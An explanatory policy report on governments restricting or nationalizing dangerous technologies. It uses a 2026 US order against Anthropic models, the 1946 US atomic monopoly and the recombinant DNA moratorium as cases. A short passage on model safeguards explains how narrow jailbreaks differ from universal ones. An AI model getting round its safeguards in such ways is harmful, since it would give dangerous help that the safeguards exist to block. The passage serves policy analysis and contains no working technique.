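# Government restriction and takeover of AI systems seen as dangerous, and the risk of reactive regulation

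## How governments restrict or take over a technology, and how a response goes wrong

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The company responded by switching both models off for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the restriction at the end of the month, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

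Governments have restricted or taken over alarming technologies before. The US Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly in 1946, American officials tried to restrict encryption software in the last decades of the twentieth century, and Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. Officials in such cases have to judge a danger while the technology is still new, and they can overreact, imposing greater burdens than the danger warrants, or underreact, with a response too weak for the danger.

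### From disclosure to ownership

People who worry about state control of AI tend to ask whether the government will nationalize a company, meaning take ownership or operational control of it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a commentary on American and Chinese policy, treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum. Well before that point a government can decide who holds a system, who may release it and who may use it. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the forms are these:

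- Disclosure duties. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make developers of powerful AI models share their safety-test results.
- Pre-release testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day route for federal officials to examine AI models before the public gets them.
- Licensing. Since 1938 American drug makers have had to prove a new drug safe before they may sell it, as FDA's *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration, recounts.
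- Withdrawal orders. In 1937 the same agency seized a poisonous medicine that was already in pharmacies and homes.
- Compulsion. Under the Defense Production Act the president can make a company fill government orders ahead of its private customers' orders.
- Ownership. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel, a partial form of what Congress did with atomic energy in 1946.

Licensing and withdrawal are restrictions because they limit who may build, release or use a technology but leave it in private hands. A moratorium, a temporary halt to some activity, is also a restriction, though scientists sometimes impose one on themselves. In practice, a voluntary test works much like a licence once companies believe they cannot release a product without it. The Cairo Review describes AI executives who already think the government expects early access to their models.

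### Models, safeguards and export law

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The company that develops it essentially owns a very large file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of the file can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and run the model there, sending customers only its answers, so they can cut off a customer at once. A developer that publishes its weights for download gives up that power, because nobody can recall the copies.

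Safeguards are measures, such as separate filtering models, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is a way of getting past them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a little help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of capabilities. The company doubted that any developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. If that is right, officials learn very little from hearing that someone has found a jailbreak, and they need to ask how much it unlocks.

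An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technology abroad. American law also treats some disclosures within the country as exports. If a firm in Texas shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, that counts as an export to India. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, calls this a deemed export. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* lists permanent residents of the United States among those exempt from the rule. The regulation, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, covers technology and source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. The rule's typical users are universities and research firms, and it is not obvious how a rule built for them applies to a customer who sees only a model's answers.

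### Fast action on good evidence

A response is reactive when officials make rules or orders quickly after an alarming event or claim, before anyone has tested the evidence. The fault is acting on untested evidence, not acting quickly. Officials were right to act very fast on the 1937 medicine.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, made a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but the law did not require a toxicity test. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Tulsa, and its laboratory then isolated the poison. The Food and Drug Administration learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned almost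 all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They and their helpers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons made, but the rest killed more than 100 people.

The inspectors were looking for a chemical cause and a single product, and if they had been wrong, one company would have lost one line of medicine. But their legal position was much weaker. Selling a poisonous drug was not illegal, so the agency charged Massengill with misbranding, arguing that the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the mixture contained none. If the product had been labeled a "solution", Ballentine notes, officials would have had no authority to recover it.

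### Why officials act too late, or on too little

Evidence that good is rare early in a technology's life. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a line quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but it had no means of foreseeing air pollution or leaded petrol. Decades later the damage was obvious, but so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things too.

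Collingridge concluded that decision-makers should stop trying to forecast and should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly, do little damage and cost little to undo. By that standard, keeping a new model on the company's servers is better than publishing its weights, and a suspension with an end date is better than a permanent ban. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that ease of correction costs money, and that someone who cannot predict harms at all cannot say how much to spend on it or whether the mistakes it guards against will be serious. Croy seems right, so decision-makers still need to do some forecasting.

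Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma is real but far from disabling. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of factory emits known pollutants. They also did well with nuclear plants and airliners, where engineers could build layers of precaution into a small number of facilities or standardized designs, and with risks that arise in research before anyone deploys the result. They struggled with new causal mechanisms, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI has more in common with these hard cases than with the easier ones.

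Officials who know too little, as in Collingridge's account, may also be surrounded by people who sound sure. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how this happens, starting from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid event gives everyone the same example. Some people then adopt the alarmed view because others seem to hold it and may know more (an informational cascade), while others voice it, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval (a reputational cascade). Each new voice makes the danger more prominent and so more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call the combination an availability cascade, and people who set out to start one availability entrepreneurs. They may work in government, the press, campaign groups or business, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or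 both.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements and judged them no threat. Frightening press stories continued, a resident named Lois Gibbs organized her neighbours, and the state health commissioner declared an emergency that August. Anyone who questioned the alarm risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 someone leaked a study of residents' chromosomes before other scientists had reviewed it, and President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families soon after the story broke. A scientific panel endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but it had no appreciable influence. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste the same year and by 1994 had allocated $13.6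 billion to clean-ups. An EPA study of 6,000 samples, finished in 1982, found no evidence of environmental contamination at the site.

Kuran and Sunstein write that campaigns that raise public alarm often do good by forcing attention onto neglected problems. They admit in a footnote that their own vivid story influences readers through the same heuristic. They propose shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and requiring peer review and cost-benefit analysis. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticizes Sunstein's trust in experts. It argues that disputes about risk are partly disputes about which way of life the law should endorse, and that an expert's calculation hides that disagreement.

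The political scientist Moshe Maor has done the most to make "overreaction" a usable term. Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, traced "too much" and "too soon" policies largely to overconfidence, the tendency to trust one's own intuitions too far. In this framework, officials can overreact to good news as well as bad, whether they overestimated their information or estimated it accurately. Maor's later work treats overreaction and underreaction as two forms of disproportionate policy. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines an overreaction as a policy whose social costs, objective or perceived, bring no offsetting benefits. Because perceived costs count, two observers can agree on every fact about an order and still disagree about whether it was excessive. Maor adds that some overreactions are deliberate. An excessive order therefore does not prove that officials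 misunderstood the danger.

### Laws that pass only after disasters

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* comes close to arguing that legislators should wait until a financial scare has passed before they act. Members of Congress who want re-election must be seen to act before anyone has established what caused a crash, so they turn to proposals already in circulation, many of them written for other problems. The resulting laws are very hard to change. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and it took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from one of the act's auditing requirements. Romano does not expect legislators to wait, and so proposes sunset clauses, which force a later review, and powers to grant exemptions.

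In drug regulation, by contrast, disasters led to stronger laws. A bill to replace the weak statute of 1906 had sat in Congress for five years when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred. The outcry led Congress to pass the bill and to strengthen it by requiring proof that new drugs were safe. In 1962, the thalidomide disaster in Europe revived another stalled bill. Coffee (2012) notes in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* that securities reform also seems to pass only after crashes, a pattern that commentators trace back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720. If protective laws rarely pass in calm times, waiting for calm can mean that they never pass.

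In both the drug case and the one Romano criticizes, a ready-made bill already existed. The 1938 bill addressed what had gone wrong, the sale of untested drugs. Romano argues that the main provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley had little evidence behind them and did nothing for financial firms in the next crisis. Disasters also do not always produce too much law. *Policy Shock*, a collection on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic gestures that mask inaction to tighter standards.

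### When a shutdown is worth ordering

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of error trade off. Officials hear that a new AI model may help criminals break into banks. Its maker needs 20 days to fix the fault, and shutting the model down for that time costs $5 million a day in lost work, or $100 million in total. If the danger is real, a shutdown prevents all the break-ins, which would otherwise cost $2 billion.

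If p is the probability that the danger is real, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × $2 billion, while the shutdown costs $100 million either way. The shutdown is therefore cheaper when p is above 5%. More generally, if a false alarm wastes F, and a missed danger costs M more than acting would have, the threshold is F/(F + M). Here F is $100 million and M is $1.9 billion, which again gives 5%. At that threshold, 19 orders in 20 would turn out to be false alarms, and officials would still have been right to give them, so an order that proves unnecessary is not necessarily an overreaction.

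The threshold depends on circumstances, such as whether criminals can get much the same help from rival models. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." If rival models mean that the shutdown prevents only a quarter of the loss, it saves $500 million instead of $2 billion when the danger is real, and the threshold rises to 20%.

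Testing changes the calculation more than anything else. This example again assumes a shutdown that prevents the whole loss, with p at 10% and a two-day test that can show, at negligible cost, whether the danger is real. If it is, a tenth of the loss occurs within those two days.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% × $2,000m = $200m |
| Shut down for 20 days without testing | $100m |
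| Leave the model on, test, and shut down only if the danger is real | 10% × ($200m + $100m) = $30m |
| Shut down for two days, test, and continue only if the danger is real | $10m + 10% × $90m = $19m |

The untested 20-day order is better than doing nothing, but it costs more than five times as much as a short pause with a test. If no quick test exists, the 5% rule applies again.

The calculation leaves out harms that outlast the shutdown. The Cairo Review warns that each ad hoc intervention gives users a reason to move to openly published models, particularly Chinese ones, that Washington cannot switch off. Collingridge would have objected more fundamentally that nobody can put a number on p for a truly new technology. But officials who order a shutdown act as if they had a number, and it is fair to ask what they based it on.

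### Questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case, starting with the atomic monopoly of 1946. What did people fear, and had anyone shown how the harm would come about? Who raised the alarm, and did they stand to gain from the rules that followed, as companies do when they shape regulation to suit themselves (regulatory capture)? What did officials know when they acted, and what could they have learned by waiting a little? Which legal tool did they use, and had legislators made it for that purpose? What losses did the response cause, and who bore them? What did the government later reverse, and how long did that take?

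## Atomic energy: the US state monopoly of 1946 to 1954

On 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima, President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which made atomic technology state property. Congress had argued over the law for ten months. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission that owned all the country's fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used to make bombs, and the plants that produced it. American companies could not own a power reactor until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. The physicists who had first alerted the government to atomic weapons spent much of the ten-month debate trying to limit its control.

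### The physicists' warnings

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and by the next spring many physicists saw that a bomb might follow. Their first approach to the American government achieved very little. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, records that a Columbia University physicist telephoned the Navy Department in March 1939 and arranged a meeting. Afterward, the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed.

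That summer two Hungarian-born physicists, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner, took the matter to Albert Einstein. In a letter to President Roosevelt, Einstein (1939) wrote that scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction soon, but that it was "much less certain" that this would lead to bombs, and that any such bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments, but he did not ask for any restrictions.

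If anything, officials underreacted. They formed an advisory committee on uranium that October, but in an interview with Weiner (1968, *Edward Condon*), the physicist Edward Condon remembered a very slow start. The committee had no interest in secrecy either. *Security Classification of Information* (Quist) describes an April 1940 meeting at which an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

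From February 1939, Szilard urged colleagues to withhold papers on fission, and in 1940 American physicists held back a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result. This is the strongest example in favour of secrecy in the atomic case, but it concerned only a few specific results, and the secrecy worked partly because the Germans had made a mistake. Germany never built a bomb, and Einstein later said that if he had known it would not, he "would have never lifted a finger" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*).

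In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, warned about American policy in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report is best known for opposing the use of the bomb on Japan without warning, but it also argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years. The committee noted that Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940, and thought the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the world's land, would surely find uranium. Once the bomb had been revealed, other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The committee wanted international control instead, perhaps beginning with the rationing of uranium ore.

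### Why scientists fought the May-Johnson bill

Two War Department lawyers drafted the first atomic energy bill before the bombing of Hiroshima, based on a 1944 proposal. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and May allowed one day of hearings. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior administrators of wartime science. Robert Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable but had "some misgivings", according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme.

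Many of the scientists who had worked under these men were appalled. The bill set up a part-time commission but gave daily power to a full-time administrator and deputy, both of whom could be military officers. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could go to prison. The maximum penalty was ten years and a $10,000 fine according to Garisto (2021), *December 1945*, but five years and $100,000 according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Szilard and a Chicago colleague told May's committee that such rules would keep young scientists out of the field.

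The May-Johnson bill also provided for a civilian commission, so McMahon and his allies were a little unfair when they later presented the dispute as one between civilians and soldiers. The scientists had a better argument about accountability. Groups from Chicago and Oak Ridge complained in a petition, quoted by the National WWII Museum, that the new body would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because it could use its own security rules to hide whatever it did.

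The scientists' campaign was new in American politics. According to Garisto, the four main project sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, under the slogan "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" Los Alamos took longest to agree, because many people there were loyal to Oppenheimer. The League of Women Voters and other civic groups joined in, May granted a second day of hearings, and Truman dropped the bill before the end of November. The scientists did stand to gain the freedom to publish and to choose their own research. But people who suspect developers of exaggerating a danger usually think the developers want rules that will keep competitors out, and these developers wanted looser control of their field.

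On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill. It met most of the scientists' objections, but Congress changed it a good deal before passing it.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Part-time commissioners with a powerful administrator and deputy | Five full-time commissioners | Five full-time commissioners, whom the president can remove for misconduct or neglect |
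| Military role | Officers may hold the two top executive posts | Very small | A liaison committee from the armed services, and an officer in charge of the weapons division |
| Information | Strict secrecy, with prison for breaches | Basic science open, related technical information restricted | Nearly everything secret until the Commission releases it, with death as the maximum penalty |

### The spy case of February 1946

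In February 1946 the public learned that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of a spy ring, and the Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called Groves to a closed session of his committee, where Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime project, had passed information to Soviet agents. Conservative members then toughened the bill's section on information, whose title changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

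Quist gives a further reason for the change. The drafters had struggled to separate basic science from technical information. The committee came to see atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable and, with spies in the news, chose to control all three.

The evidence of spying was sound, unlike the evidence at Love Canal, but only part of the remedy addressed the problem. Nunn May was a trusted insider who had passed on information despite wartime rules that were already extremely strict. The Act's requirement that the FBI investigate people before they could see secret data did address the risk from insiders. Blanket secrecy, however, mainly affected people who had no thought of spying, such as university physicists and engineers at electrical companies.

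### Ownership, patents and restricted data

Under the Act, anyone who held fissionable material lost title to it and received compensation. The Commission could lend material for research or medicine, but never enough to make a bomb. It owned all production plants except small research facilities, and could hire private contractors to run its plants.

The Act did not explicitly ban atomic power, but in practice it prevented private companies from owning a normal power station reactor. A company could in principle apply for a licence to use atomic energy once the Commission had reported to Congress on that use and 90 days of session had passed. But such a licence could not cover an activity that produced fissionable material, and a reactor fuelled with ordinary uranium produces plutonium, which is fissionable.

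Congress also abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and inventors had to report such work to the Commission within 60 days. Senator Eugene Millikin of Colorado spoke for 90 minutes in defence of the strict patent rules when the House and Senate met to reconcile their bills. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, presents this as an attempt by an investor in rival energy to hold back atomic power. It also quotes Byron Miller, who helped to write the law and thought Millikin was right because taxpayers had paid for the entire field. Miller's explanation is enough to account for the rules, and Millikin's investments alone are not enough evidence for the blog's suspicion.

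The most unusual clause covered "restricted data", which Congress defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except whatever the Commission decided it could safely publish. Ordinary government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. Restricted data, as Quist explains, is "born classified", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person with no government connection works it out alone. Someone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face execution, a much harsher penalty than the prison terms in the bill the scientists had defeated.

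The doctrine is still in force, and a court has tested it only once. In 1979 the government obtained a temporary injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing a hydrogen bomb article compiled from public sources. The case ended without settling whether the doctrine was constitutional.

### What legislators understood

McMahon's committee took Condon as its scientific adviser and spent much of November and December 1945 studying physics. Wang (2001) writes in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* that Condon also helped to draft the bill. Condon did not believe that secrecy could preserve an American lead, because foreign scientists would make the same discoveries. Some members of Congress agreed, including Representative Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House and argued that the advantage in weapons could only be temporary.

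Her opponents replied that openness would "give away the secret of the bomb", but there was no single secret to give away. Franck and colleagues had pointed out that the basic physics was common knowledge and that the British knew most of the rest, apart from particular engineering processes. Hiroshima had also shown other countries that a bomb would work. The remaining secrets were a large number of engineering details, which were worth protecting but would lose their value as others solved the same problems.

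Condon's advice did not prevail, and it later did him great harm. In 1948 Representative J. Parnell Thomas, who had fought civilian control, issued a report that called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security." Wang finds that the report did not accuse him of any specific improper or unlawful act. Most scientists probably saw it as a warning of what could happen to an adviser who doubted the value of secrecy.

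Members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the bomb, and British physicists went to Los Alamos and Berkeley as a result. In 1944 the two leaders agreed to continue working together after the war. The Senate had never seen either agreement, and American officials could not find their copy of the second. The Act barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. It exempted only international agreements that the Senate or Congress approved, so the wartime agreements did not qualify.

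McMahon told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no McMahon Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement. He may have been flattering Churchill, since the spy Groves had named was British and the mood of 1946 would not have favoured sharing atomic information with anyone. But Congress did break a promise it did not know about, and the executive branch could have prevented this by telling a few senators.

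### Britain, the Soviet test and private power

Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. British anger at the Act contributed to the decision to build it, although Britain still saw itself as a great power and might have built one anyway. Congress allowed some exchanges of data with other nations in 1951, and full nuclear cooperation with Britain resumed in 1958.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The Chicago committee's estimate of three or four years was nearly right. Soviet scientists had help from spies, notably Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Without the stolen details the test might have come later, so it does not show that secrecy was useless. But much of the theft took place during the war, and a law passed in 1946 could not undo it.

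The damage to private nuclear power is harder to measure. Condon told Weiner that in 1945, while still at the electrical company Westinghouse, he advised its managers to pursue reactors for naval vessels, especially submarines, because nobody knew what the security rules would be or whether atomic electricity could compete with coal. The first uncertainty came from government control, but the second would have held companies back under any law.

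Events after 1954 also suggest that the monopoly was only part of the problem. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under licence, but few rushed to do so. Accidents at research reactors had made them afraid of lawsuits, and Congress had to cap their liability in 1957. The government also kept ownership of the fissionable material until 1964. The monopoly therefore delayed private nuclear power, but probably by less than the eight years it lasted.

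Secrecy also made the work less safe. Quist reports a claim that strict limits on sharing knowledge within the wartime project nearly led to an accidental chain reaction at a plant in Oak Ridge. The Commission both promoted and regulated atomic energy. In the 1960s critics accused it of lax rules on radiation, and by 1975 it no longer existed and a separate agency had taken over its regulatory work. The petitioners of 1945 had foreseen something like this when they objected to a body that outsiders could not review.

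### The case for the monopoly

Defenders of the Act can point first to civilian control of the weapons. Groves wanted the armed forces to have a much larger role, but under the Act the Commission could make bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the armed forces received them only when the president ordered it. If the May-Johnson bill had passed, officers might have run the whole programme before anyone had settled who could decide to use an atomic bomb.

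State ownership was also a suitable response to the danger. Franck and colleagues expected that within ten years a bomb containing about 20 kilograms of active material could destroy three square miles of a city. A mistake by one private owner could have been catastrophic, and the material was scarce enough for a single agency to track. No private American group ever acquired a bomb. Other countries did, but the Act was never likely to stop a determined government. International control might have, but negotiations with the Soviet Union to establish it failed.

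Officials had been working on legislation since 1944, and the McMahon bill went through months of hearings, so the monopoly was not a hasty measure either. Congress stated in the first section that it could not yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy and that any law would need revision. Collingridge described the same difficulty in predicting a technology's effects early on. Congress revised the ownership rules within eight years, but the secrecy clause, which it had tightened after the spy scandal, has lasted about eighty years.

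On this evidence, government ownership of bomb material was justified and the secrecy went too far. The ban on private reactors was a reasonable precaution in 1946, when no one had a commercial reactor to sell, but it became harder to defend as companies and foreign governments made progress on reactors.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments take authority over every technology that alters the balance of power between states, and that AI is now following the same course. Atomic energy is the obvious precedent, and in some ways a good one. In both cases, people who built the technology warned about it early. Congress could not separate the science of the atom from its military uses, and a general-purpose AI model is at least as hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Foreign rivals also limit what secrecy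 can achieve. Grogan lists several Chinese laboratories that publish highly capable models, so an American lead in AI might well be shorter than the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, much as the 1946 Act shut out Britain.

The comparison fails on ownership because the bomb was a government project from the start. The Army already controlled the plants and the material in 1946, and the Act mostly moved them to another part of the government. There were few private owners to compensate and no customers to cut off. AI companies were built with private money and sell to the public. Grogan reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, and that Amazon, which had put in $8 billion, held a stake worth $60.6 billion. Anyone who proposes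 state ownership of such a company has to say how the government would pay for it and what would happen to the businesses that use its models every day. A takeover could disrupt work that people already depend on, while the benefits Congress gave up in 1946 were ones that atomic power might bring later.

Controlling model weights is also very different from controlling plutonium. Plutonium came from enormous plants, and inspectors could weigh it, whereas a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place. Grogan suggests that a government could secure its own supply of AI without owning any company, by running models with published weights. It would then not depend on a supplier, but everyone else could download the same weights. This approach therefore wouldn't provide the exclusive control that Congress sought in 1946, when its main aim was to keep others from getting the bomb.

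## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium begun by scientists, 1974 to the early 1980s

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments. Time's *Doomsday* compared the request to the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep atomic data from Germany, the last time scientists had tried to police themselves like this. The biologists' warning led to federal research guidelines, a moratorium in one city and more than a dozen bills in Congress, but no federal law. Officials began loosening the guidelines within three years, whereas the atomic secrecy clause of 1946 is still in force.

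### What biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often different species. They use enzymes to cut out a stretch of DNA and attach it to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign gene too, and it may make whatever the gene codes for. Bacteria with the human insulin gene, for example, can produce insulin for people with diabetes.

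The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of them dangerous. Biologists worried that altered bacteria might escape, perhaps inside a laboratory worker, and spread genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or genes from a virus that causes cancer.

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus called SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 can make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and some scientists suspected that it caused cancer in people. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to object, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. Berg dismissed the objection at first, then talked to friends and colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. Another reason for concern, according to the National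 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, was that more and more of the people handling viruses were biochemists, who thought of them as chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits.

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

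### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

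The evidence was no better than in many cases of reactive regulation, but the response was narrow and temporary, and the signers asked for experiments to measure the hazards. They also had nothing obvious to gain from raising an alarm. Cohen and Boyer both signed, and Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute, reports that the scientists behind the first cloning experiments filed for a patent worth millions, so their financial interest lay in wide use of the method.

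About 150 scientists, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, attended the meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed to let most of the work resume, provided that containment matched the estimated risk. They continued to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and with toxin genes.

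Two of the participants' ideas shaped the rules that followed. One was to use disabled bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so that safety would not depend entirely on walls and procedures. The other was to make protection strictest at the start and change it as knowledge improved. The participants said that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

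### Graded containment

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they were stricter than those recommended at Asilomar. They assigned each permitted experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological one, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard microbiological practice |
| P2 | A few extra precautions, such as not creating aerosols |
| P3 | Negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
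| P4 | Airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving, as for the most dangerous known pathogens |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, which is unlikely to colonize the human bowel |
| EK2 | A K-12 strain so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that researchers have also tested by feeding it to animals |

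The National Institutes of Health (1976) applied the guidelines, which were not law, to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and could enforce them by withholding money. Johnson (1982), in a briefing for Congress titled *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies chose to comply. The NIH could regulate nearly the whole field this way because university scientists depended on its grants. A funding agency would have much less power over AI companies that raise their money privately.

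### How the alarm reached Cambridge

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the renovation in a local paper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's own debate. According to Distillations, the night before the debate she had seen *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a lethal microbe from space. A *Boston Phoenix* cover story in June, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years.

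The first hearing took place on the day the NIH released its guidelines, and Maxine Singer, an organizer of Asilomar, brought a copy. Vellucci asked the scientists for a "100% certain guarantee" that there was no risk, which no scientist could honestly give. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, replied that no recombinant experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked what he would do if one did.

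Clem soon decided that he could not judge the technical risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had been developed. He objected that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who opposed the research, compared the guidelines to safety rules written by the tobacco industry. This was a better argument than Vellucci's because the council could not settle a dispute between Nobel laureates about bacteria, but it could see that scientists who wanted to do the experiments had largely written the rules.

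Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant work in the city, which Ptashne said would stop nearly every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a much milder three-month "good faith" moratorium. Some later histories describe it as covering all recombinant work, but *Current Opinion*, written that year by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, reports that it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council later extended the moratorium by three months while a citizens' board studied the question.

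### The lay review board

In a City of Cambridge letter (1976) to the council, the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why the board was made up of residents with no stake in the research. He had rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the disagreement was among scientists, and few who knew the subject would have an open mind.

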